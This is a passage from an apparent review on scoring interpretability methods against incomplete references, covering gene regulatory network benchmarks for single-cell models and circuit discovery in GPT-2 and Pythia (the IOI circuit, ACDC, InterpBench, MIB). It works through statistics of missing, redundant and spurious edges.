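Finally, a screen in K562 cells measures effects only in that cell line. In the 2023 collection, the experiments that best recovered curated targets of human RUNX1 mostly used leukaemia cells, which were also the most common cells in the curated papers on RUNX1. Predictions don't transfer easily between cell types either. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* tested 13 methods and baselines on 25 datasets and found none that did so consistently.

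### The feature-response test on Geneformer

Kendiukhov's sparse-autoencoder (SAE) study, published in March 2026, combined both kinds of reference. He used cells in which CRISPRi had silenced one of 100 genes, 48 of which were transcription factors with TRRUST entries. He ran 20 cells per gene through Geneformer and compared their SAE feature activations at layer 11 with those of untreated cells. Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, with an average of 2.54 features per gene.

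The responding features matched the factor's TRRUST targets for only three of the 48 factors (6.2%), far below the 30% he had set as the criterion for success.

The autoencoder had seen only K562 cells, which might have left it without features for many regulatory programmes. Kendiukhov therefore trained new autoencoders on a mixture of K562 cells and 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells. He found no matching factors at layer 0, four at layer 5, five at layer 11 and one at layer 17. He concluded that better training data for the autoencoder barely helped, so Geneformer itself must be the bottleneck.

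The counts are too small to support that conclusion. If each factor were tested once at the 5% level and none of the matches were real, 48 factors would produce three or more matches 43% of the time and five or more 9% of the time. Taking the best of four layers would make five or more matches even more likely. The first autoencoder matched MAX, PHB2 and SRF, and the second matched ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB, with no overlap. Kendiukhov attributes this pattern to random variation, which seems right, but then the change from three to five can't be used to locate a bottleneck.

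Most of the other explanations also remained possible with the new autoencoders, because the test still used K562 cells, with 20 cells per silenced gene, and still used TRRUST as the reference. Gaps in TRRUST alone could hide many correct matches. If it recorded one in twenty of a factor's true targets, a feature whose 20 top genes were all true targets would contain one recorded target on average, and none 36% of the time.

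Another difficulty is that Geneformer receives the silenced cell's own expression profile as input. If silencing a factor changes its targets, features active on those targets can change too, even if the model has learned no link between the factor and the targets. A match would therefore be weak evidence that Geneformer has learned regulation. And if the targets didn't change measurably in those 20 cells, the input would contain no change for even a perfect model to detect.

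The most useful added control would be to run the same test without the model. Kendiukhov could take the genes whose measured expression changed most in the same 20 cells and check how often they match the factor's TRRUST targets. If only three or four factors passed, the data and TRRUST would explain the low score. If 30 passed, the features would be missing information present in the input. Geneformer or the autoencoder could have lost it, and a probe on Geneformer's original activations could help tell which.

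Further changes would separate the remaining explanations.

| Change to the test | What a clear rise in matches would indicate |
|---|---|
| Use all available cells instead of 20 per gene | Limited power |
| Replace TRRUST with targets from binding experiments in K562 cells | Missing entries or cell-type mismatch |
| Thin those K562 targets to TRRUST's number per factor | Cell-type mismatch, since coverage is then as low as TRRUST's |

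The first change looks feasible because the K562 dataset in Kendiukhov's attention study has roughly 300 cells per silenced gene. The review *AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks* similarly recommends that researchers using any such benchmark report how complete the labels are and the highest score the data allow.

The 92% figure also needs a control. The test compared gene positions rather than cells, and each cell contributes about 2,000 positions. Positions from the same cell are not independent, so ordinary differences between two small groups of cells may look significant. Repeating the test on random groups of 20 untreated cells would show how often a feature appears to respond when no gene has been silenced.

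### A simulated network with known answers

The simulation by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues includes the kind of ceiling that the Geneformer test lacks. Each of their 128 genes has ten regulators, with random signs and strengths. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the state of a cell, it changes at an average rate of $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ holds the regulatory relations, $\mathbf{b}$ is a baseline and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is the push that a perturbation gives to one gene. The direct effects of the perturbation are

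$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

Once the cells have settled, the average rate of change is zero, and solving for $\mathbf{x}$ shows that the perturbation has shifted its average by

$$\mathbf{t} = -\mathbf{A}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

This total includes every indirect effect, so the researchers have two complete references, one for direct relations and one for overall responses. A real screen can't separate the direct relations from the overall responses.

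The researchers analysed the model trained on these cells using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a prediction through the network and divides the credit among the inputs. One set of scores measured the credit assigned to the input that specifies the perturbation, and another measured the credit assigned to the perturbed gene's expression in the untreated cell. For comparison, the researchers also scored the expression changes in the simulated cells, which served as the ceiling, and the changes the model predicted.

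The changes in the cells agreed with the network substantially better than anything derived from the model. Credit assigned to the perturbation input agreed about as well as the model's predictions. Credit assigned to the gene's expression identified direct relations better than chance. It scored higher against the true network than against all 999 degree-preserving rewirings, which gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with that many rewirings. But the improvement over chance was modest, and these scores did not recover the sign of an effect or the size of the total response.

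The attributions were more informative about the model itself. Removing the perturbation input lowered the average correlation between predicted and observed responses from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depended on it. Across perturbations, the share of attribution given to this input had a rank correlation of 0.897 with prediction accuracy, or 0.666 after adjusting for properties of the predicted changes, such as their size. Researchers could use this share to flag unreliable predictions without a regulatory database.

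Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then deliberately made the reference incomplete. For each perturbation, they assumed a researcher knew only which of the six most strongly responding genes were direct targets. All the scores recovered these known targets better than they recovered randomly chosen genes or the targets of a different perturbation, but none did significantly better on them than on the degree-preserving rewirings. The scores favoured genes that respond strongly, but didn't distinguish direct targets from indirect ones among them. One of these scores had passed the degree-preserving test with the complete reference, so using a small reference made of strong responders can cause a test to miss a real result.

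The simulation provides little evidence about literature bias, because every gene has the same number of regulators and no gene is better studied than another. It is useful for showing what the scores can recover when missing entries and wrong cell types are not a problem.

### How often binding and response agree

Outside a simulation, researchers often treat a gene as a direct target if a factor binds near it and silencing the factor changes the gene's expression. They usually locate binding with ChIP-seq, which isolates a protein with the DNA attached to it and sequences that DNA. In the K562 data from the 2020 comparison, the median share of bound genes that responded to silencing was below 0.5%.

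Better experiments considerably raise the agreement between binding and response. For 12 yeast factors, the same researchers combined a newer binding method with the 15-minute responses and found that, on average, 61.7% of a factor's ten most strongly bound genes responded. *ConnecTF* reports that bound genes overlapped significantly with both activated and repressed genes for nine of 14 plant factors. Most of the regulated genes in that study were bound, but so were many more genes that were not regulated.

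Rapid depletion and newer data don't entirely remove the disagreement between binding and perturbation experiments. *Low overlap of transcription factor DNA binding and regulatory targets* (2025) covers nearly all yeast transcription factors and still finds limited overlap between the genes they bind and the genes they regulate. Even when the researchers depleted factors rapidly, many of the genes that responded were far from any detectable binding site. Either the binding experiments miss sites, or some regulation works in ways that those experiments can't detect.

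Two experiments of the same kind may not agree much better. The 2023 collection compares the 500 top-ranked genes from pairs of experiments, and the table gives the average number of genes that a pair shares.

| Experiments compared | Same regulator | Different regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Two binding experiments | 57 | 22 |
| Two perturbations, human | 32 | 28 |
| Two perturbations, mouse | 29 | 21 |
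| One binding, one perturbation | 20 | 17 |

Two random lists of 500 genes, drawn from 20,000, would share 12 or 13 on average. Lists from human perturbations of different regulators share more than twice that many, and lists from perturbations of the same regulator share only four more than that. Most of the agreement therefore comes from genes that respond to many perturbations. This pattern also explains why a single ranking by variance outperformed attention in Kendiukhov's study. Some genes are similarly common in binding data. For example, GPAA1 had a binding site nearby in 104 of the 129 human experiments, which covered all eight regulators.

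The experiments in the table also used different tissues and methods, so the low numbers don't mean any single experiment is wrong. Combining many experiments recovered part of the signal. For human ASCL1, a ranking that pooled all binding and perturbation data matched curated targets better than any individual experiment did.

### Rankings that change with the reference

If references disagree this much, the ranking of methods may depend on which reference a researcher chooses. Benchmarks have long used several references. *Network methods for diagonal integration of unpaired single-cell multiomics data* describes BEELINE, a 2020 benchmark that compared 12 algorithms using synthetic networks, small models curated from the literature, and larger regulatory networks.

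*Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (Kendiukhov, 2026) measured how often two methods swap ranks when one part of the evaluation changes. It compared six methods, including scGPT attention, GENIE3 and random baselines.

| What changes | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|
| Reference network | 34 of 106 (32.1%) |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 (19.3%) |
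| Set of candidate edges | 22 of 135 (16.3%) |
| How gene names are matched | 0 of 165 |

Moving from BEELINE's reference to DoRothEA and TRRUST combined reversed 42.9% of pairs, not far from the 50% that random orders would give.

Some of these swaps are probably noise, because a swap counts however small the difference between the methods, and the order of two random baselines has no meaning. Kendiukhov's screening results allow a partial check for the candidate-edge comparisons. Pairs that started with similar scores later swapped places about 24% of the time, compared with about 11% for the other pairs, so close scores explain some swaps but not all. The reference comparison, which used only immune cells, has no equivalent check.

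Kendiukhov also reports that a change in the share of candidates that count as true never made two methods swap places on its own. This follows from his definitions, because he writes the difference between two methods as that share times a second term, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign. Uniform gaps likewise multiply every method's AUPRC by the same $c$. A difference in overall coverage therefore can't by itself make methods swap places between references, so the cause must be uneven gaps, different kinds of relation or noise.

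Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, moved scoring further from curated databases with CausalBench, which scores methods against both biological annotations and statistical measures based on the perturbation data. According to *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, a review, the benchmark includes more than 200,000 data points from K562 and RPE1 cells, and methods that used the interventions did not significantly outperform methods that ignored them. Synthetic benchmarks had suggested a clear advantage for using interventions. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* reports that approaches developed for CausalBench did better than the existing causal methods. This may reflect real progress or a good fit to this particular benchmark.

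*geneRNIB* assumes that no universally accepted ground truth exists and that regulation depends strongly on context. It rescores earlier networks whenever it adds a feature such as a new dataset or measure, so a rank on its leaderboard needs a date, just as a score against Swiss-Prot needs a release. Reporting results against several references now takes little extra work, because the software package BenGRN offers one based on binding plus perturbation, one curated from the literature and one from genome-wide perturbation screens.

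### What agreement between references adds

A relation that appears in two references is more likely to be true than one that appears in only one, provided that the references rarely make the same mistake. The 2020 study derives how much of the overlap between binding and response could still be wrong. Let $B$ be the number of bound genes, $R$ the number that respond, $M$ the number that do both and $G$ the number of genes tested. If the overlap contains a share $s$ of the direct targets, there are at most $M/s$ direct targets in total. The other bound genes have binding that does nothing, and the other responding genes are indirect targets. If these two groups overlap only by chance, the expected share of false targets in the overlap is at least

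$$\frac{(B - M/s)(R - M/s)}{G\,M}$$

as long as both brackets are positive. Take the median yeast values of 17, 318 and three, about 6,000 genes in total, and an overlap that contains 80% of the direct targets. There are then at most 3.75 direct targets, which is 1.2% of the responding genes and 22% of the bound ones. In the overlap, up to 77% could be direct targets. Requiring agreement makes a large difference, but at least 23% of the overlap would still be false on average.

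That calculation assumes the two kinds of error are independent. If genes with useless binding were twice as likely as others to respond indirectly, the minimum would double to 46%. This is a realistic concern if genes that many regulators bind, such as GPAA1, also respond to many perturbations. Agreement is more convincing when it is specific to one regulator. ASCL1 bound a site in the gene SHB in all 16 human ASCL1 experiments, while other regulators bound it in only two of 113 experiments. SHB's expression also changed in seven of eight experiments that perturbed ASCL1.

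The biases of a curated database and a perturbation screen differ more than those of two databases, but they still overlap. Screens detect changes more easily in highly expressed genes, and Stoeger and colleagues found that a gene's RNA level helps predict how many papers are published about it. A method that favours highly expressed genes could therefore score well against both references. Researchers need to run the single-gene baselines and degree-preserving controls separately for each reference.

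A relation's absence from both references is weak evidence against it. A little-studied factor with weak effects on rarely expressed genes could have many true targets that neither reference records. Agreement between the references also does not show that a model uses a relation, because both describe cells rather than the model.

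## Published circuits as reference answers

Researchers have no database to consult, so they usually compare a new circuit in a language model with a published one for the same behaviour. One of the most widely used published circuits comes from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

GPT-2 small usually continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's, averaged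 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out something close to this procedure, and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
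| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and signal where |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
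| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. They then reran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's output along one route with its output from the altered copy. A fall in the logit difference means the route carried information needed for the task.

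The researchers first patched the direct routes to the output and found three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero). A separate check of these heads' weights showed that they copy names reliably. The researchers then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Two more rounds of this search found the duplicate token and induction heads, then the previous token heads.

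Finally, they tested the circuit alone by replacing every other head's output with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell to about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

### Scoring a search by what it recovers

Finding circuits by hand is slow, so researchers soon tried to automate it, and they used the hand-made circuits to check the results. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the model and works from the output back to the input. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from an altered prompt and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

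Conmy and colleagues treated the edges of the published circuit as positives and all others as negatives, then computed AUROC by varying the threshold. They compared ACDC with two older methods, one that ranks components by importance and one that learns a mask over them. These are the scores for the IOI circuit:

| What the search tries to preserve | Replacement signal | ACDC | Importance ranking | Learned mask |
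|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output probabilities | Altered prompt | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Logit difference | Altered prompt | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 |
| All output probabilities | Zeros | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |

ACDC ranks first in one row and last in another, even though both rows use the same model and reference circuit. A researcher who picks the setting that best recovers the IOI circuit has therefore fitted the method to one reference, and the method may work less well elsewhere.

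Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits probably include superfluous edges and lack important ones. The missing edges would barely change AUROC. The IOI reference has 1,041 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. If another 1,041 edges belonged in the circuit but were missing at random, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.89.

The gaps are unlikely to be random, though, because a search can only find what its experiment can detect. ACDC tends to miss the negative name movers, which work against the correct answer. It never found them when set to preserve the logit difference, and found them only at very small thresholds when set to preserve all output probabilities. Comparison with the hand-made reference exposed this failure. If ACDC's own output had been the reference, finding the negative heads would have lowered a better method's precision.

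### Parts that matter only when others are missing

Wang and colleagues almost missed the backup name movers. To check for further copies of the name movers, they removed all three at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over. Only four of these had behaved much like name movers before the removal. The researchers suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

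Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why standard searches overlook such parts. They describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate and build each kind in a toy transformer where two heads feed one receiving component. The table gives that component's output.

| Gate | Both inputs intact | One input removed | Both inputs removed |
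|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Most searches start with both of a gate's inputs intact and remove one. This lowers the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, so each input to an OR gate looks irrelevant. Searches that start with both inputs removed and restore one find the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but miss those to AND gates.

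ACDC finds only one input of a two-input OR gate. It deletes the first input it tests, which makes the other one essential, so the search order determines which input stays in the circuit. Faster methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect, with all other edges intact, find neither input.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran each search in both directions and combined the results. They tested GPT-2 small on three tasks, including IOI, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a combined circuit hurt the model's performance more than deleting an ordinary circuit of the same size, which suggests that fewer backup routes were left. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs disagreed on average on about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and 90 fewer with a method that learns a mask. For these two methods, the ordinary and combined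 circuits were about equally faithful, so faithfulness scores could not have revealed that the ordinary circuits omitted backup routes.

In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. The numbers of AND and OR edges are less informative. Chen and colleagues classed an edge as AND if only removal found it and as OR if only restoration did, and they kept the circuits found by the two methods about equal in size. Two sets of equal size have equally many unshared members, so the nearly equal numbers of AND and OR edges from ACDC may reflect the matched sizes rather than anything about GPT-2.

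Redundancy makes overlap scores hard to interpret. Suppose a behaviour can run through either edge in each of ten pairs, and two searches each keep one edge per pair at random. Both circuits work perfectly, but they share only five edges on average, so scoring one against the other gives an average precision and recall of 0.50. A third search that found all 20 edges would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.50 against either circuit, because closed-world scoring counts the ten working edges missing from the reference as errors.

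### A test for missing parts

Wang and colleagues proposed a test of completeness that needs no reference. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if, for every set of parts $K$ within it,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

The circuit without $K$ should perform like the model without $K$. If $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary faithfulness test, and if $K$ is the whole circuit, it tests whether the model can still do the task without the circuit. If a model has two identical routes to the answer and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit is perfectly faithful. But removing that route leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model can still use the second route, so the circuit fails the test.

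Chen and colleagues used only the case where $K$ is the whole circuit. This takes much less compute, but a circuit can pass with only one input from each AND gate, because deleting one input is enough to break the gate.

Even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The IOI circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. The same tests exposed gaps in a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. But the simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the IOI circuit's was off by 0.46, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete circuit.

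But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, the IOI circuit failed too. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and was similarly large for the simpler circuit. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the published circuit does not include.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also checked the IOI circuit for superfluous heads. For each head in the circuit, the paper looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With those other heads removed, every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference. By these tests, the circuit resembles a carefully curated database that has few wrong entries but is missing an unknown number.

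### Correct parts scored as errors

The IOI circuit has a known gap because Wang and colleagues included only attention heads and left the feed-forward blocks for later work. In their early experiments, removing the first of these blocks hurt performance, and removing all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

This gap affects current scores. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for circuit research and validates six search algorithms on the IOI task. It compares each algorithm's 15 top-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit and measures faithfulness in two ways.

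| Algorithm | Reference heads found, out of 15 | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, everything else set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

The three EAP methods, which use gradients, each ranked the first feed-forward block among their top 15 components. The block is scored as a false positive, but experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the model needs it, so it is very probably a correct finding. Using only 15 heads as the reference answer creates more of these apparent false positives. The published circuit has 26 heads, so an algorithm loses precision if it finds one of the other 11, even though the original paper includes them.

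CD-T is the most striking case. None of its top 15 components is a reference head, and Seth and colleagues present it as a faithful selection that differs from the published circuit. But the faithfulness scores appear to cover a much larger circuit than those 15 components, and that circuit may include reference heads. The same setting keeps 70% of components elsewhere in the study, which would be about 109 of the 156 in GPT-2 small. If the 94 components below the top 15 were chosen at random, they would include about ten of the reference heads. The table also comes from a single run.

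The other rows still show that overlap with the reference is a poor predictor of faithfulness. EAP-GP found the most reference heads, yet its circuit kept only 22% of the behaviour when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, compared with 88% for EAP. In principle, this can happen when the behaviour depends on an AND gate, because a circuit that matches the reference almost everywhere can still fail if it lacks one essential input.

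ACDC's score of two heads out of 15 looks poor next to the AUROC of 0.880 that Conmy and colleagues reported for it when they scored components of the same published circuit. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to their protocol, which converts ACDC's variable-sized set of edges into a fixed number of components. Reports of an overlap score should therefore describe the protocol as well as name the reference.

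### Which circuits get published

There seems to be no systematic count of published circuits, but the known ones are a narrow sample. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues listed five behaviours with a complete circuit from earlier work. Two were in GPT-2 small, one was in a four-layer language model, and two were in tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. In 2026, Seth and colleagues still described circuit discovery as largely confined to a standard set of tasks. They attributed this to the data that many methods need, in which each prompt is paired with a matching altered version. Such pairs are easy to produce for IOI templates but hard to produce for ordinary text.

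Literature bias helps keep the sample of published circuits narrow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives several reasons for studying IOI in GPT-2 small, one of which is that its findings can be compared with existing work on that circuit. This is a sensible choice for any single project, but well-studied genes attract further studies in the same way. Success on IOI is also little evidence that a method works on behaviours nobody has mapped.

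The reference also covers a narrow range of prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra "Mary", which the circuit does not explain. A search that used more varied text might find parts that handle such cases, and lose precision because the reference omits them. Larger models may differ too. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names as the name movers do.

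Another problem is that an AI agent built on a language model may recall a well-known circuit instead of discovering it, much as a language model can recall the abstracts behind TRRUST. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the numbers of individual heads, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An unpublished circuit would make a fairer test.

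### Many circuits for one behaviour

All this assumes that there is one correct circuit, even if the reference records it incompletely. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and must then produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

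The table compares circuits from the same condition. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The F1 column converts this overlap into the score one run's circuit would get if another run's circuit were the reference. The last column is a circuit's accuracy on another run's prompts divided by its accuracy on its own run's prompts.

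| Model | Overlap between runs | F1 of one run against another | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.89 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.65 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.56 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, an ACDC circuit scored against another ACDC circuit for the same task would get an F1 of 0.56, although the circuits worked equally well on each other's prompts. A new method that scored 0.56 against one of these circuits could therefore be as good as ACDC.

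Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, at 0.366 in Pythia-1.4b, and this difference was statistically reliable in every model. Two tests suggest that the models still copy rare and common words by largely the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in only one band's circuit and added them to the edges that all conditions shared. The added edges helped the other conditions 81–97% as much as they helped the band they came from. In the four larger models, swapping internal activations between bands also left the copying intact at least 94% of the time.

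These tests could have missed real differences, so the researchers built a case where the mechanisms do differ. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, removing components directly confirmed that the two rules used different parts. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

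The frequency bands may still differ slightly, because the band-specific edges helped their own band more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the way they corrupted activations, since the advantage disappears when they use zeros instead. But with zeros, the circuits of the three largest models barely work, so there is little left to compare. The main evidence also comes from one family of models and one search algorithm, although a smaller study of grammatical agreement gave similar results.

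The experiment shows that a set of edges can overlap with a reference circuit without being faithful. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges shared by all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, yet they would have a precision of 1 if scored against any of the five circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. This makes a reference more stable, but not necessarily more complete. In the example with ten pairs of interchangeable edges, exactly one edge of each pair always appears in most of the three runs, so the reference still omits the backup. Keeping every edge that appears in any run would capture both edges of a pair 75% of the time, but would also admit more noise.

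Non-uniqueness may not be limited to redundant edges. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and enumerated all the possible explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced a network without error, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size. Toy networks may exaggerate the problem, but the Pythia results show that at least the first kind of ambiguity, between circuits, persists in real language models.

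### Why the comparison with databases breaks down

Published circuits share many of the problems of incomplete references in biology. Correct findings look like errors when the reference omits them, as with the first feed-forward block, and most of the work is on popular tasks. Validation can also be circular. Path patching, which was used to find the IOI circuit, and ACDC both corrupt one route in an otherwise intact model, so both overlook inputs to OR gates. ACDC therefore agrees with the IOI circuit partly because the two methods are similar.

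A reference circuit is an earlier claim about the same model, and what belongs in it depends on the prompts, the replacement signal, the threshold, and whether the researcher counts heads or edges. A search that changes any of these may disagree with the reference without either being wrong. The main difference from a gene database is that the database records facts about cells, and whether one gene regulates another doesn't depend on how a curator searched.

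This undermines the corrections that rely on the labelled share, because dividing precision by $c$ requires a fixed set of true edges. Capture–recapture on two ACDC runs would estimate the number of edges ACDC might select, rather than the number the model uses. With the overlap in Pythia-1.4b and circuits of equal size, the estimate would be 1.8 times the size of either circuit, but another algorithm or threshold would give a different total.

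A researcher could define the set, for example, as every edge whose removal changes the logit difference by at least 1% after some combination of other edges has been removed. The labelled share would then be well defined for the chosen prompts and kind of removal, but measuring it would require searching an enormous number of combinations.

Circuit researchers have one advantage over biologists because they can test any unmatched component directly on the model, within minutes and as often as they like. They can also build a model around a known circuit, so they know the right answer in advance.

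## Known mechanisms and intervention tests

The published IOI circuit has gaps. Researchers can avoid them by building a model around a known circuit or by intervening on an ordinary model, but both methods involve choices that can change the conclusion.

### Building the answer into a model

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer. The program might reverse a sequence, or compute what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". Tracr assigns each step to attention heads and feed-forward blocks and sets their weights without training, so the programmer knows which components carry out each step.

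Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero, which could make the circuit unrealistically easy to find. InterpBench instead contains 86 small transformers trained to follow specified circuits. The circuits for 85 of them come from Tracr programs, and the other uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

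Training starts by assigning each component of the compiled model $P$ to a component of a new model $M$. Let $M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the output of $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes the value it would have on another input $s$. If $V'$ is the component assigned to $V$, $U$ is a component with no assigned role, and $y_b$ is the correct output, training reduces two losses alongside the ordinary error:

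$$\text{Loss}\big(P_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ M_{V' \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ M_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

The first loss makes $V'$ play the same role as $V$. The second penalises the model if a component outside the circuit influences the answer, as happened when Gupta and colleagues left this loss out. With both losses, they trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data had the intended effect.

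Even a known circuit can be an incomplete reference. Swapping values between inputs only reveals information that varies between them, so a component outside the circuit can still add the same constant on every input. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside the circuit with their average values had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did.

The edges in InterpBench's circuit diagrams are less certain than the components. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that keeping only those edges can cut off signals that the specified components normally send. On one task the diagram has 30 edges, but they kept 587 to be sure of preserving the original computation. A method scored against the 30 edges could therefore lose precision for finding others that matter.

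### Missed and spurious edges

A known circuit lets a researcher measure two error rates for a search method. The miss rate $m$ is the share of edges in the circuit that the method fails to report, and the spurious rate $f$ is the share of edges outside the circuit that it reports. Suppose a known circuit has 100 of a model's 10,000 edges, and a method reports 100 edges, of which 80 are in the circuit. Then $m$ is 0.20 and $f$ is 20/9,900, or about 0.002.

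If both rates carried over to a naturally trained model, they would reveal how many of its edges belong to the mechanism. For a method that reports $n$ of the model's $N$ edges, the estimated number of true edges is

$$R = \frac{n - fN}{1 - m - f}$$

With 500 reported edges in a model with 32,000 edges, roughly the number in GPT-2 small, $R$ is about 546 and 87% of the reported edges are right. But if the spurious rate $f$ on the natural model were 0.01 instead of 0.002, a difference of less than one percentage point, only 36% would be right and most of the circuit would be wrong.

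Gupta and colleagues compare methods by AUROC, so anyone who needs $m$ and $f$ must measure them at the threshold they plan to use. On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had looked about equal on hand-made circuits. EAP did poorly. EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several points between two inputs, did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC, but a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

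They also noticed that gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the swaps were perfect. This would put some gradient methods at a disadvantage that they might not have in ordinary models.

### Do the results carry over?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides data to check this. It scores the same methods on one model with a built-in IOI circuit and on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It also fixes the altered prompts and keeps some test data private so that researchers can't tune their methods to it.

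The right circuit for an ordinary model is unknown, so MIB scores behaviour. A method supplies circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's edges, for ten values of $k$ from 0.001 to 1. If $D$ is the average logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced, the faithfulness of a circuit in the full model $M$ is

$$f(k) = \frac{D(C_k) - D(\varnothing)}{D(M) - D(\varnothing)}$$

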